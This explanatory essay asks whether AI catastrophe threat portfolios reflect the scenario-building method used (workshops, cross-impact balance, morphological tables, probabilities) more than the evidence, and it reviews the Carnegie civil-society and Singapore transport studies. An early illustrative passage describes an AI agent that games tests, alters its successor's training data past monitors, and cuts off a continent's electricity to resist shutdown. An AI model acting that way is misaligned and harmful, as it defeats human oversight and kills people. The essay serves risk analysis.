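# How much AI catastrophe threat models depend on the method used to generate them

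## What an AI threat model is and how a method can shape it

An AI threat model describes, step by step, how a hazard involving AI leads to a specified harm. The hazard is the source of the risk, such as a dangerous capability or a fault in training, and the harm is the damage people suffer. Researchers, companies and governments concerned with AI catastrophe (loosely, harm on the scale of millions of deaths or severe disruption of the political order) cannot examine every way the technology might go wrong, so they work from a fairly short list of threat models. The set that an organisation or a field works on is its threat portfolio.

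Abrupt loss of control is a catastrophe in which AI systems escape human control within a short, identifiable event. In one threat model of it, a company uses an AI agent to write its software. The hazard is that the agent, rewarded in training for passing tests, learned to get high marks by any means. The company lets the agent help train its successor, and the agent alters the training data so that the successor has the same fault. The monitoring staff miss the change, and power companies buy the successor to run their grids. When operators try to shut it down, the successor cuts off electricity across a continent, and the harm is the deaths that follow.

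Changing a few links produces a quite different threat model. In gradual loss of human influence, no agent tampers with anything. Officials and managers hand over one decision after another because AI systems decide faster and more cheaply, until nobody can take the decisions back. Closer monitoring of training might prevent the abrupt catastrophe but would do little about the gradual one, so it matters a good deal whether a portfolio contains both.

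Definitions of "threat model" vary. Convergence Analysis, an organisation that works on AI governance strategy, reserves the term for routes to existential catastrophe, which covers extinction, permanent human disempowerment and permanent dystopia. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines "risk modeling" as both tracing the causal steps from hazard to harm and estimating the likelihood and severity of each path. It reserves "threat modeling" for paths that usually involve an adversary intent on harm. The wide sense given above requires neither an adversary nor extinction, which suits the question of what gets onto a list in the first place.

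Convergence Analysis also observes that portfolios have gaps. One common division of AI dangers has four parts: malicious use, racing between developers, organisational accidents and rogue AI. Most discussions of existential risk cover only some of these, and many cover rogue AI alone. The writers may have had evidence against the threats they omitted, or they may have used a method that never led them to consider those threats. A method effect is a difference in output that arises when analysts change only the method and keep the evidence and participants the same. The question is how much of a portfolio such effects explain.

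Practical advice already assumes that the choice of method affects which risks are found. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) recommend that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs as well as people or better on a wide variety of cognitive tasks, use several techniques in any given situation to understand the risks more completely. They base this advice on a review of practice in finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, not on a trial of the techniques on the same material.

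### Four families of method

Most of the methods share a few terms. A factor is something, such as the pace of AI progress, that may turn out in several ways. Each of those ways is a state, and a scenario is one combination of states, usually told as a story.

Intuitive logics is the workshop method that many companies call scenario planning. Participants draw on what they know, often after interviews with the decision makers who will use the result. A facilitator asks them to pick the key uncertainties, often two, and to write a story for each combination of outcomes. This produces a handful of stories, four in the standard version. Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) write in *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems* that the stories are meant to explore the "limits of possibility", regardless of how probable they are.

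In cross-impact balance, analysts fix a set of factors and their possible states, then ask experts to score how strongly each state promotes or hinders every other. The scores may also come from literature reviews or experienced estimation, according to the Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)*. A computer then keeps the combinations of states that form internally consistent scenarios. Internal consistency measures how well the parts of a scenario support one another, not how probable the scenario is, so a perfectly consistent scenario may be very unlikely. ZIRIUS's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis Lab*, the web page of the Stuttgart group behind the method, recommends it for subjects that people understand only qualitatively but that are too complex to think through unaided. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023), by the method's inventor, Weimer-Jehle,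 argues that intuition cannot reliably handle so many interactions. Ten factors have 90 possible influences on one another. If half of them matter, anyone building a scenario by intuition has to weigh about 45 relationships together, whereas a well-known psychological estimate is that people can reliably handle about seven interacting elements.

Morphological analysis also starts from factors and states, which the analysts set out in a table with one column per factor. They form every combination of one state from each column, then discard any that contains a pair of states experts judge cannot occur together. The remaining list may still be long. *The current state of scenario development*, by Bishop, Hines and Collins, counts more than two dozen scenario techniques and notes that a morphological table of five factors with three states each already gives 3⁵ = 243 combinations before any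 are discarded. It treats the two-axis workshop grid as a special case of morphological analysis, with two columns and two states in each. If that is right, the workshop and the table differ mainly in size and in how people discard combinations, and the two families are less distinct than they look.

Probabilistic methods start from events or from the steps leading to a disaster. Experts assign a probability to each, often assuming that the earlier steps have happened, and analysts combine these numbers, for example by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. The result is a probability for one event or for each of several end states. In trend-impact analysis, which is also a probabilistic method, analysts extend a historical trend and then adjust it for unprecedented events, based on how probable and how disruptive experts consider them.

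Other divisions differ, particularly in how they treat cross-impact analysis. In 1987 Huss and Honton separated intuitive logics, trend-impact analysis and cross-impact analysis. In 2005 Bradfield and colleagues grouped trend-impact and cross-impact analysis as "probabilistic modified trends" and added a French school, La Prospective. Crawford sets the two schemes side by side in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*. Bradfield explains in *Scenario success criteria* (2012) that the two techniques were grouped because both mathematically adjust an extrapolation of past data. Bishop and colleagues grant that the same people developed both techniques and that both are quantitative, but see little other similarity.

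The name "cross-impact" also covers two different methods. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer invented in 1966, uses probabilities throughout. As Gordon describes it in *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), experts estimate how likely each event is and then, for every pair, how the probability of one would change if the other occurred, for example from 0.50 to 0.75. In cross-impact balance, experts instead score promotion and hindrance. The method neither uses nor produces probabilities, so classing it as probabilistic because of its name would be a mistake. Sources can also label the same study differently. Koessler and Schuett list a 2023 study of AI futures by Kilian and colleagues as cross-impact analysis, while Convergence Analysis describes it as morphological analysis, so a comparison of methods has to go by what people did rather than what the method was called.

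### Where the method can alter the result

A method can affect a portfolio at five points: the choice of factors, the number of states, the rule for discarding combinations, the number of scenarios kept, and whether anyone asks about likelihood.

Gordon points out that any influence analysts leave out of their set of events drops out of the study completely. Yet they can't include everything, because n events make n² − n pairs to judge. Most studies have between ten and forty events, which means between 90 and 1,560 judgements. A two-axis workshop uses far fewer factors. Bradfield says that narrowing a long list of forces to a few critical uncertainties involves considerable subjective judgement, and that a group may pass over matters it knows little about. If nobody lists the readiness of officials to defer to AI advice, gradual loss of human influence is very unlikely to appear in the output,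 whatever the evidence for it.

The number of states each factor has can force a change in the whole analysis. Convergence Analysis gives some examples from AI. The economist Anton Korinek used one factor, the time until AGI, with three states. The AI company Anthropic used another, the difficulty of making AI safe, also with three. Combining the two gives nine scenarios, few enough for a person to think through one at a time. Hua and Belfield, who studied the enforceability of EU competition law under different courses of AI development, had enough factors and states for 486 combinations, so they examined the factors mostly one by one. This approach misses the effects of factors in combination. For example, someone who would generally rather have AGI in twenty years than in five might prefer the earlier date if safety turned out to be easy, and reviewing each factor separately would not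 show this.

Rules for discarding combinations differ more than the term "plausible scenarios" suggests. In a workshop, a scenario is plausible if the group can agree that it is reasonable, and Wright and colleagues call this kind of plausibility "socially-negotiated". Morphological analysts drop a combination if parts of it are incompatible. Cross-impact balance also requires the states in a combination to support one another, so it discards futures that are possible but weakly supported. Some programs also correct experts' estimates. Bishop and colleagues describe SMIC, a program by the French futurist Michel Godet, which adjusts the probabilities that experts supply whenever these break the laws of probability, so part of what looks like evidence is a product of the method.

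The method can also determine how many stories are kept. Two axes yield four stories even if the material would support three or nine, and the portfolio omits any threat that occurs only in the discarded combinations. The number of stories also affects how people use them. Bishop and colleagues report that practitioners gave up the once-common set of a best, a worst and a middle case because clients almost always chose the middle.

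*Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* (Millett, 2014) recounts that, of two pioneering corporate teams in the early 1970s, Ian Wilson's at General Electric attached intuitive probabilities to its scenarios and Pierre Wack's at Royal Dutch Shell did not. The choice matters for catastrophes because a disaster that might be kept as one of four scenarios without a number is liable to be dropped from a list once it is given a probability of one in a thousand. Asking for numbers also draws attention to whatever people can already measure. Touzet and colleagues find that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly measure what models can do, and that what gets a number tends to depend more on which measurements are available than on any causal account of how the harm would come about.

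### Two tests, and what spoils them

A method could affect a threat model at these points, and two tests help show whether it does. In a fixed-evidence test, analysts apply different methods to the same material and compare the resulting threats. In a fixed-method test, they keep the method the same and change the evidence or the team.

A difference between methods tells us little unless it exceeds the difference between teams using the same method. Suppose a workshop and a cross-impact balance study of the same documents agree on only half of their threats. If two workshops with different participants also agree on only half, the first disagreement may be due to the teams rather than the methods.

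Holding evidence fixed is also difficult. Workshop participants never score every pair of states, so someone has to supply extra judgements before their material can be used in a cross-impact balance study. Those judgements are new evidence, or at least new opinion. The two are hard to separate here anyway. Bishop and colleagues conclude that most scenario techniques are based mainly on judgement, and that some of the quantitative ones only express that judgement as numbers.

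We can't tell from a casual comparison of the General Electric and Shell scenarios why they differ. The teams produced different numbers of futures (four and two), and only one used probabilities. But Wilson's team at General Electric was studying the American consumer market up to 1980, while Wack's team at Shell was studying international oil up to 2000, and the two companies had different concerns. Any of these differences could have affected the scenarios. The typology of van Notten and his co-authors (2003) helps separate them by classifying scenario projects by goal, process design and content. Technique is only one part of the process, alongside such things as resources and institutional conditions.

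Participants are the most obvious confound. Wright and colleagues describe intuitive logics as an exercise for a team of managers, usually from one organisation, with an outside facilitator, whereas the probabilistic and French schools depend on expert consultants who know the quantitative tools. Changing the method therefore tends to change the participants, which spoils a test that holds the evidence fixed. Purpose is another confound, since a group that wants to widen its thinking has reason to keep strange futures that a group with a decision to make next month will drop. The sponsor often sets the agenda too. In the standard workshop procedure that Bradfield describes, the first step is to find out what worries the client's decision makers. An insurer and an AI developer could both follow this procedure, read the same reports and identify different threats. In a fixed-method test, that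 difference would look like an effect of the team or its evidence. Sponsors also choose methods, so a method may be associated with certain threats only because the same kind of client favours both.

Smaller differences, such as the time allowed, can also distort a comparison of methods. Bradfield watched groups of MBA students work through a well-known procedure and concluded that a compressed timetable is likely to produce superficial combinations of factors that everyone already knew. Comparing a hurried workshop with a leisurely matrix exercise therefore tests time pressure as much as method. Presentation may also affect how the results are judged. ZIRIUS lists a semi-experimental study of how plausible people find scenarios in the intuitive-logics and cross-impact balance formats. When judges rate the output of two methods, it would help to put both in the same format first.

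### A strong claim and a weak one

The weak claim is that the choice of method affects which threat models enter a portfolio or how high they rank. The strong claim is that AI threat portfolios reflect method more than evidence.

A fixed-evidence test supports the weak claim if switching methods changes the threats more than rerunning a single method does. Evidence against the claim would require a series of such tests, on varied material, that found no difference beyond the usual variation between runs. The difference must be in content, as when gradual loss of human influence appears under one method but not another. A difference in form, such as one method producing four stories and another a probability, is not enough because it follows trivially from the instructions.

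Testing the strong claim requires varying both the method and the evidence, because the claim compares their effects. It gains support if changing the method changes the portfolio substantially, while important new evidence put through the same method changes it little. It loses support if people using very different methods on the same material arrive at the same threats, or if portfolios change when the evidence does, for example after AI agents do something in safety tests that nobody had seen before. Even if the strong claim were true, the threats in a portfolio might be real, but a threat's absence from the portfolio would not be evidence against it.

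There is some reason to take the strong claim seriously before running any tests. Touzet and colleagues stress that there is little historical data on AI risk and that developers poorly understand the inner workings of the systems they train. When data are scarce, the method has more room to shape the answer. This is a reason to run the tests, but it doesn't predict their results. Agreement between methods also needs careful interpretation. If the experts all start with the same three or four threats in mind, every method will produce those threats, and the portfolio will reflect the choice of experts rather than the method or the evidence.

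## One body of evidence, four workshop methods

One early attempt at a fixed-evidence test concerned the future of civil society (roughly, the charities, clubs, campaigns and volunteer groups that belong to neither government nor business) rather than AI. In 2007 the Carnegie UK Trust, a non-profit organisation, published material on civil society in Britain and Ireland up to 2025, including a list of factors, which it called "drivers of change". The project had also gathered interviews with stakeholders. Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz, two professional futurists who had worked on the project, applied four scenario-building methods to this material to see whether the method made a difference. Their study, "Roads Less Travelled", appeared in the Journal of Futures Studies in 2009, and a shorter version is a chapter of *CLA 2.0* (2015), edited by Inayatullah and Milojević.

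Curry and Schultz held two workshops at the Futures Company, Curry's consultancy, with colleagues and some outside guests, and tried two methods in each. They concluded that different methods unequivocally produce different scenarios. The scenarios did differ, but other things besides the method also changed between sessions.

### The two-by-two matrix

The two-by-two matrix, the usual form of intuitive logics, was an obvious choice because it dominates scenario work for business in the northern hemisphere. Most of the procedure comes before anyone draws the matrix. According to Wright and colleagues, published versions have from five steps to fifteen or more. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns set out the standard eight-step version in *Evaluation of some of the recent enhancements of the "Intuitive Logics" method*.

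In stage 1 the group agrees on the issue of concern, the working process and how many years ahead to look. In stage 2 participants first work alone, writing one driving force on each note, and then add more as a group. The sample notes that Wright, Bradfield and Cairns show include free internet access in community buildings and the speed at which IT systems become obsolete. One is numbered 124, so there can be many notes. In stage 3 the group sorts the notes into clusters, works out what causes what within each, and names each cluster. Interest rates, land zoning, developers' interest in city centres and confidence in the housing market might all go into a cluster called "level of growth in inner city housing". In stage 4 the group defines two extreme but plausible outcomes for every cluster, such as a building boom and a standstill.

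Stage 5 excludes most of the material from the scenario frame. The group places each cluster on a chart of impact on the issue against predictability, and picks the two that best combine high impact with low predictability. These become factors A and B. In stage 6 the group combines their extreme outcomes (A1 or A2 with B1 or B2) into four frames. In stage 7 it lists broad descriptors for each frame, and in stage 8 sub-groups write the storylines, including the key events, their order and the reasons for them.

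Because of the ranking in stage 5, a cluster that the group thinks important but predictable never becomes an axis, and goes into all four stories in the same state. If the group is wrongly confident about it, all four stories share the mistake. Status may also affect the ranking. Wright and colleagues point out that nothing in the basic procedure offsets differences in status, and that junior participants may keep quiet about opinions their managers would dislike.

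Two axes also leave much of each story up to its writers. Suppose the group has ten clusters with two outcomes each. Fixing A and B leaves eight clusters open, so each quadrant of the matrix is compatible with 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The sub-group that writes the story picks one of these, or leaves some clusters out, guided only by its own sense of what is plausible. In a workshop on AI with the pace of progress and the strictness of regulation as axes, officials' readiness to defer to AI advice would be among the factors left open. Gradual loss of human influence might then appear in one story, in all four or in none, depending on who wrote them. Writers of single storylines about AI, such as *AI 2027*, have at least as much freedom. Someone comparing the finished stories can't easily tell which differences come from the axes and which from the writers.

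Writing scenarios can also narrow the results and make people too sure of them. Wright, Bradfield and Cairns argue that reasoning forwards from causes to effects comes easily but yields scenarios that are "plausible but not very surprising", because people rely on familiar causes and on whatever is in the news. In their alternative, the backwards logic method, a group starts from an extreme success or failure in meeting its objectives and asks what could have caused it. The group then asks whether something still more extreme is plausible and, if it decides not, writes down why. This is closer to a search for threat models because it starts from the harm. A story with many events can be no more probable than its least probable event, but Wright and colleagues expect people who write such a story to come to think it more likely than it is, although writing several different stories may help.

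For the civil-society material, two colleagues who had not worked on the Carnegie project drafted the axes, and the workshop refined them. One axis ran from top-down to bottom-up relations between institutions and individuals, the other from "my identity" to "our identity". In the first story, a fragile state holds on to power by turning people against outsiders, calls frequent referendums, and tolerates civil society only where it serves national goals. In another, social networks build momentum around popular issues, and companies take up volunteering to improve their reputations. A third describes a "coffee house" society with a weak centre, where civil society links ethnic and cultural groups. In a fourth, the state and those groups negotiate a strong national identity, while the people it excludes drift towards violence.

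All four stories are about a nation state. The summaries contain nothing on climate change or ageing, and little that crosses borders apart from diasporas. Curry and Schultz found that filling in the quadrants felt like solving a puzzle and could become tedious. They noticed few flashes of insight, and one participant said afterwards that the group had looked at the four worlds from outside without trying to place itself in them. Disruptive change may come from a driver that nobody chose as an axis, so Curry and Schultz call the matrix's comforting appearance of covering the whole range of possible futures partly an illusion.

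### Three other ways through the same material

Sohail Inayatullah developed causal layered analysis in the early 1990s to examine what underlies the way people talk about a problem. Participants begin with the "litany", the headlines and common wisdom about the issue. They then look for the systems and social causes behind it, the worldview behind those, and finally the myth or metaphor at the bottom. To build a scenario, they change the worldview or the metaphor and work back up, asking what the other layers would then look like.

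Participants produced about 25 litany statements, such as the prediction that nobody would volunteer for anything by 2025, and grouped them into three themes, each of which led to a scenario. In the first, civil society was the guardian of future generations and of the non-human world. In the second, people used digital technology to rebuild their local communities. In the third, civil society organisations had to earn a hearing from a mandarin class by the quality of their work. These scenarios ranged from the international to the local, while the matrix scenarios had all stayed at the national level. The conversation was also broader, taking in history, philosophy and other cultures, and the questions about who was privileged and who was silenced were sharper than the talk of winners and losers during the matrix exercise. But participants struggled with the systems layer because there were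 no experts on civil society in the room.

The local scenario had a threat as its theme, "the collapse of the local", but it described a recovery. Participants started from a fragmented world in which nobody had time for anybody, then disrupted that picture and built something else, as the method required. A reader who saw only the finished scenarios might conclude that the group had never thought about collapse.

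The Manoa method, which Schultz developed in Hawaii, is meant to produce futures at least 25 years out that are as different from the present as possible. Participants choose three to five emerging issues, map the consequences of each, and discuss how these consequences would affect one another, without the scores or probabilities used in cross-impact methods. They then check the scenario's depth of detail against an ethnographic inventory, a checklist that brings in social structures and beliefs, and give the scenario a title or metaphor. Bishop and colleagues classify the method as a technique for describing the expected future, but Curry and Schultz consider this a mistake.

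The method needs emerging issues, but the Carnegie list consisted of established drivers, so the organisers picked the three that looked newest: a more varied spirituality, the surveillance state, and long, healthy lives. Participants imagined shamanism as a growth industry, safer communities with less policing, a backlash against surveillance, and young workers stuck behind colleagues who never retire. These were the most vivid results. They were also the furthest from the question, because participants described society in general and the method leaves the implications for civil society to a later step. The mood was playful, and people talked across one another until looking for connections between the three issues slowed them down.

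The scenario archetypes method gives participants ready-made outlines of futures. Researchers in Hawaii derived six of these from a survey of forecasts available in the 1970s: continued growth, a disciplined society that excludes outsiders, environmental sustainability, transformation by technology, spiritual transcendence, and collapse. Participants worked in pairs to sort cards with the drivers and interview quotations into these outlines. Civil society became more businesslike under continued growth, needed licences in the disciplined society, hosted the debate about climate change in the sustainable future, organised around issues more than places in the technological one, and shrank to small self-help groups in the spiritual one. These results stayed closest to the question but offered few details of how each future might come about. Curry and Schultz thought this was perhaps the least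 successful session, because people needed to know the archetypes well before they could use them. The most useful discussion was about drivers that fitted several archetypes, which suggested that those drivers were ambiguous or needed splitting up.

Participants skipped the sixth archetype, collapse, because they were short of time. It was the only outright catastrophe that any of the four methods required, and nobody rejected it because of the evidence. The evidence wasn't the reason for including it either, since the template contains collapse whatever the subject. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also has collapse among its four archetypes, alongside baseline, new equilibrium and transformation. An organisation that uses such a template will have a catastrophe in its portfolio without anybody having to decide to add one, as they would with a two-axis method.

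### What a repeat run would have shown

Curry and Schultz describe the work as a pilot, and as an "exploratory comparison" in a passage of the original article quoted by the Future Fabulators project. The work has several weaknesses as a test of how the choice of method affects the results.

The source material was the same throughout, but each session received a different part of it. The matrix session started from axes that two people had drafted beforehand, the Manoa session from three hand-picked drivers, and the archetype session from a deck of drivers and quotations. Surveillance is prominent in the Manoa scenario partly because someone chose it as a starting point. The Manoa method favours new issues, but someone had to judge that these three were the newest. The Manoa session also came straight after the matrix session, and Curry and Schultz could not tell whether energy fell because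 the task was hard or because it was late. They say that haste did not materially affect the outcome. This is hard to reconcile with their blaming lack of time for the missing collapse scenario, for the Manoa session producing one scenario when the matrix session produced four, and for that one scenario's lack of depth after three of the five steps.

The two authors also assessed the conversations themselves, partly by how energetic the room seemed. Both knew the Carnegie material well, and one had developed a method in the trial. Their observations may still be right, but a reader should therefore give more weight to what the scenarios contained than to how lively the sessions felt.

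The scenarios share more content than the conclusion suggests. An overbearing state appears in the matrix story about the fragile regime, in the disciplined archetype with its licensed charities, and in the Manoa material on surveillance. In the causal layered analysis session, one of the litany statements described civil society as the only defence against the state. All four methods therefore produced this threat, though they gave it very different prominence. This fits the weak claim better if that claim is about how a method ranks threats rather than which threats it lists.

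The most serious gap is that each method was used in only one session. Suppose a judge scores every session on some feature of its scenarios, such as how many distinct threats they contain. That gives one score for each of the four methods, which can't show how much scores vary when the method stays the same. Any differences among the four scores could come from the methods or from ordinary variation between sessions. If two separate groups had used each method, the difference between groups using the same method would give a first estimate of that variation, which could then be compared with the differences between methods.

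The check matters for differences in content, such as whether a second group using the matrix would also have left out ageing. It matters less for the national scale of the archetype scenarios, because their outlines already set that scale.

The Carnegie project had already done a rough repeat run, using causal layered analysis in large group workshops to develop scenarios from the same research. Curry and Schultz set those scenarios aside so that all four methods would start on a similar footing. That was reasonable for their purpose, but comparing the two sets would have given some idea of how much one method's output varies on the same evidence. The comparison would have been imperfect because the groups differed in size.

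Curry and Schultz also report one accidental test in which the method stayed the same and the evidence changed. The "my identity" and "our identity" axis was nearly identical to one from the Futures Company's recent work for a development charity. They suspect that axes tend to recur within a field. This gives some support to the strong claim, since new material led to an old axis. But the same firm did both pieces of work on related subjects, and the axis may have recurred because it mattered in both.

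Of the four methods, only the two-by-two matrix belongs to the families compared here. The study includes no cross-impact balance, full morphological table or probabilities. It also has no repeat runs, so we don't know how much of the difference among the workshops, if any, was due to method. We therefore can't infer from it that a workshop and a calculation would differ even more.

### Later experiments

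Researchers have tested few scenario approaches for effectiveness, as Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues (2023) note in *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*. Part of the reason is a principled objection to experiments. The management scholar Henry Mintzberg argued in 1977 that a laboratory removes the complexity that determines how organisations behave. A scenario exercise has many steps, and its effect may depend on all of them together, on the people and on the setting. Derbyshire, Belton and colleagues accept most of this but still think single steps are worth testing. They also distinguish direct replication, which repeats a procedure as closely as possible, from conceptual replication, which tests the same idea by other means. The missing repeat run should be a direct replication, as far as a workshop allows it.

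Much of the experimental work tests whether scenarios help. *The Effects of Scenarios on Decision-Making Quality in Early Design* (Parolin, McAloone and Pigosso, 2023) reports a quasi-experiment with engineers that measured whether scenarios improved their decisions about developing technology. It compares having scenarios with not having them, so it doesn't show which method leads to which scenarios. A 1989 experiment by Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner did compare methods, but for making group decisions. It tested ordinary consensus-seeking against two procedures that force disagreement. In one, a sub-group attacks another's proposal, and in the other, sub-groups develop rival proposals and debate them. Participants rated both adversarial procedures higher for the quality of the outcome and for the questioning of assumptions, but those ratings may reflect how thorough the argument felt.

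In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) varied one word in stage 4 of intuitive logics, where a group sets the two extreme outcomes of a cluster. They recruited 264 graduates online and gave them causal diagrams, some simple and some complex, about COVID-19 deaths in England and UK house prices. Each participant saw the current figure and then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. Some were asked for "plausible" values, as in the standard procedure, others for "probable" values, and others for "surprising" ones.

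The word people were given affected the gap between their high and low values, but the complexity of the diagram did not. For house prices, the gap averaged £174,000 with the simple diagram and £213,000 with the complex one when people were asked for surprising values, £100,000 and £83,000 for plausible values, and £66,000 and £85,000 for probable values. The difference between "plausible" and "probable" was small for house prices and not statistically significant for deaths. This counts against the view of intuitive logics advocates, who prefer "plausible" because they expect it to stretch people's thinking further than "probable" would. The result for deaths is less reliable. In one of the "surprising" groups, the average gap was about 40,000 deaths with a standard deviation of about 124,000, so a few very large guesses probably account for much of that average.

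If one word can roughly double the range of outcomes that people consider, two facilitators who both say they use intuitive logics may not be using the same method in practice. A difference between a matrix workshop and some other exercise could come from the wording of one instruction. The experiment is a limited guide to workshops because the participants were not experts, worked alone for about twenty minutes, supplied numbers, and did not have to think of threats missing from the diagram.

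It also gives an idea of how large a proper comparison of workshops would need to be. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues calculated that they needed 249 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. A workshop produces one set of scenarios however many people attend, so detecting an effect of the same standardised size between three workshop methods would take about 249 workshops. With eight people in each, that is nearly 2,000 participants. Larger effects would show up with far fewer workshops, but even twenty on the same material would be a big undertaking. Analysts working on Singapore's national scenarios and on climate scenarios avoided running new workshops by rechecking finished scenarios with cross-impact balance.

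## Workshop scenarios rechecked with cross-impact balance

An analyst rechecks a workshop scenario by writing it as a combination of states and checking whether cross-impact balance keeps that combination. Kurniawan (2018) did this in *Discovering Alternative Scenarios for Sustainable Urban Transportation* for a Singapore workshop on how people would get around the city in 2040. He worried that a dominant group could use a workshop's search for consensus to push its own agenda, and that the discussion might then contain "missing" storylines that nobody wrote up.

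The participants had produced two scenarios, called Telephone and Coconut Tree. Kurniawan described the city's future with five factors.

| Factor | States |
|---|---|
| E-commerce | pre-emptive purchase (retailers send goods before customers think of buying them); e-social shopping (friends shop together in online malls); retail malls makeover (shops deliver to the home and malls become social spaces); need for touchy feely (people insist on shopping in person) |
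| Innovation capacity | single ecosystem (home-grown innovation); collaboration (joint research among innovation hubs); export innovation (Singapore improves foreign innovations and sells them on); first adopter (the government takes up innovations before anyone else) |
| Multi-zone district | organic evolution (unplanned growth); two-layer city (different kinds of transport above and below ground); freight nation (a city planned around moving goods); time-division multiplex (people may travel for 18 hours a day, and goods move in the other six) |
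| Personal mobility device | first and last mile (commuters use a device to get to and from public transport); PMD-everything (people own travel pods that go anywhere in the city); walking nation |
| Virtual travel | virtual everything (virtual reality replaces most trips); access-as-a-service (only certain privileged groups travel virtually); virtual-not-reality (virtual reality never catches on) |

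Three factors have four states and two have three, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 576 combinations.

In most studies of this kind, experts consider each pair of states and judge whether the first, with nothing else known, would make the second more likely, less likely or neither. If it has an effect, they rate it as slight, moderate or strong. These judgments become scores from −3 to +3. Kurniawan instead took his scores from the recorded discussion in one of the workshop's break-out sessions. If people often said that telecommuting would reduce travel, for example, he inferred that telecommuting had a strong influence on travel.

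### The arithmetic of one scenario

The test checks a scenario one factor at a time. For each possible state of the factor, the analyst adds up the scores it receives from the scenario's states for the other factors. The scenario passes on that factor if the state it includes has the highest total or ties for it. A scenario is internally consistent if it passes on every factor.

Let zᵢ be the scenario's state for factor i, and let C(zᵢ → s) be the score that this state gives to state s of factor j. The total for s is T(s) = Σ C(zᵢ → s), summed over every factor i except j. Consistency requires T(zⱼ) ≥ T(s) for every factor j and every state s of that factor.

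Telephone combines pre-emptive purchase, export innovation, organic evolution, PMD-everything and access-as-a-service. For e-commerce, Kurniawan's matrix gives these scores:

| Telephone's other states | Pre-emptive purchase | E-social shopping | Retail malls makeover | Need for touchy feely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export innovation | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Organic evolution | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| PMD-everything | 1 | 0 | −3 | 2 |
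| Access-as-a-service | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Total** | **2** | **1** | **−6** | **3** |

In the Telephone scenario, pre-emptive purchase scores 2 and shopping in person scores 3, so the scenario fails on e-commerce. Two of the three points for shopping in person come from travel pods, perhaps because people who can travel anywhere easily will go to the shops.

The same sums for the other factors show how far Telephone is from passing. Scenario 5, one of those the algorithm found, is a useful comparison because it shares organic evolution and PMD-everything with Telephone. Its other states are the need for touchy feely, first adopter and virtual-not-reality.

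| Factor | Telephone: own state | Telephone: best rival | Scenario 5: own state | Scenario 5: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-commerce | 2 | 3 | 6 | −1 |
| Innovation capacity | 0 | 1 | 3 | −1 |
| Multi-zone district | 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| Personal mobility device | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Virtual travel | 0 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Telephone fails on four factors and passes on the district only by a tie. Scenario 5 passes on all five factors, one of them by a tie. Coconut Tree, which combines retail malls makeover, single ecosystem, two-layer city, walking nation and access-as-a-service, fails on three factors: e-commerce (−1 against 3), innovation (0 against 1) and the district (3 against 4).

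Analysts also measure a scenario's inconsistency by its worst shortfall, which is zero for a perfectly consistent scenario. Telephone's worst shortfall is 3, on the mobility device, and Coconut Tree's is 4, on e-commerce.

Only five of the 576 combinations pass on every factor, and neither workshop scenario is among them. In three of the five, virtual reality has replaced most trips, the city has two layers and people walk. Two of these have pre-emptive purchase and the third has e-social shopping. In the other two, virtual reality has failed to catch on, people shop in person and the city grows without a plan. They differ only in whether people use mobility devices for every journey or just to reach public transport.

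### What the matrix could not contain

The lack of a match is not very surprising, because two combinations picked at random would both miss the five consistent ones about 98% of the time. Partial overlap is more informative. Coconut Tree shares three of its five states with one of the algorithm's scenarios, so the group came fairly close to it. Telephone shares at most two with any of them. If an analyst twice replaces all of Telephone's losing states with winners, recalculating each time, this high-tech story becomes one of the two consistent scenarios in which virtual reality fails.

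Kurniawan notes that most participants had engineering backgrounds, which may explain why they wrote technology-driven scenarios. The algorithm also found "socially-inclined" scenarios, in which people resist new technology. The scores it used came from remarks made in the same workshop, so those remarks supported a kind of future that the participants did not write up. This is the study's best evidence that the method affects which scenarios are produced.

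However, both workshop scenarios contain access-as-a-service, where only the privileged can travel virtually, and none of the algorithm's five does. Access-as-a-service is the middle state for virtual travel, and almost every state that affects virtual travel promotes one extreme, hinders the other and leaves the middle at zero. Its total score can never exceed 1, and reaches 1 only if the city is planned around freight or rations travel by the hour. The participants took unequal access seriously, but the algorithm left it out because the coded discussion contains hardly anything about what would cause it. In a search for threats, the same method could miss a danger that everyone recognises if nobody has explained how it would come about.

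A related problem is that eight of the 20 possible influences among the five factors are zero throughout. A zero may mean that participants saw no influence, or that nobody happened to mention one. Virtual travel is the only factor with any effect on innovation or on mobility devices, so Telephone's failures on those two factors both follow from its single choice of access-as-a-service and shouldn't be counted as separate evidence against it.

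Small changes in coding can also matter. If Kurniawan had scored the effect of travel pods on shopping in person as 1 instead of 2, Telephone would have tied on e-commerce and passed that check, though its other three failures would remain. His rule for strength counts a frequent remark as a strong influence. He doubted the workshop's consensus because a dominant participant could sway it, but such a participant could also influence the matrix by talking a lot.

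The Singapore study is therefore a better fixed-evidence test than the civil-society trial, because the algorithm worked on what people had actually said at the workshop. It still lacks a repeat run, in which a second person would code the same recording without seeing the first matrix. Comparing the two sets of scenarios would show how much of the difference between the workshop's results and the algorithm's came from the coder. The repeat would take a few days' work.

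### The climate storylines

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, published a much more influential set of stories about how population, the economy and technology might develop up to 2100. Modellers turned these stories into projections of greenhouse gas emissions. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* contains four storylines and six illustrative scenarios based on them, and it calls all six scenarios "equally sound".

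The IPCC considered consistency but relied on its writers' judgement. It says the writing team matched population projections to the storylines it thought they fitted. It also argues that known relationships between the driving forces rule out a free choice of numbers. Some freedom remained, though, because a middling level of world energy use could come from medium population growth with medium use per person, or from high growth with low use per person, or the reverse.

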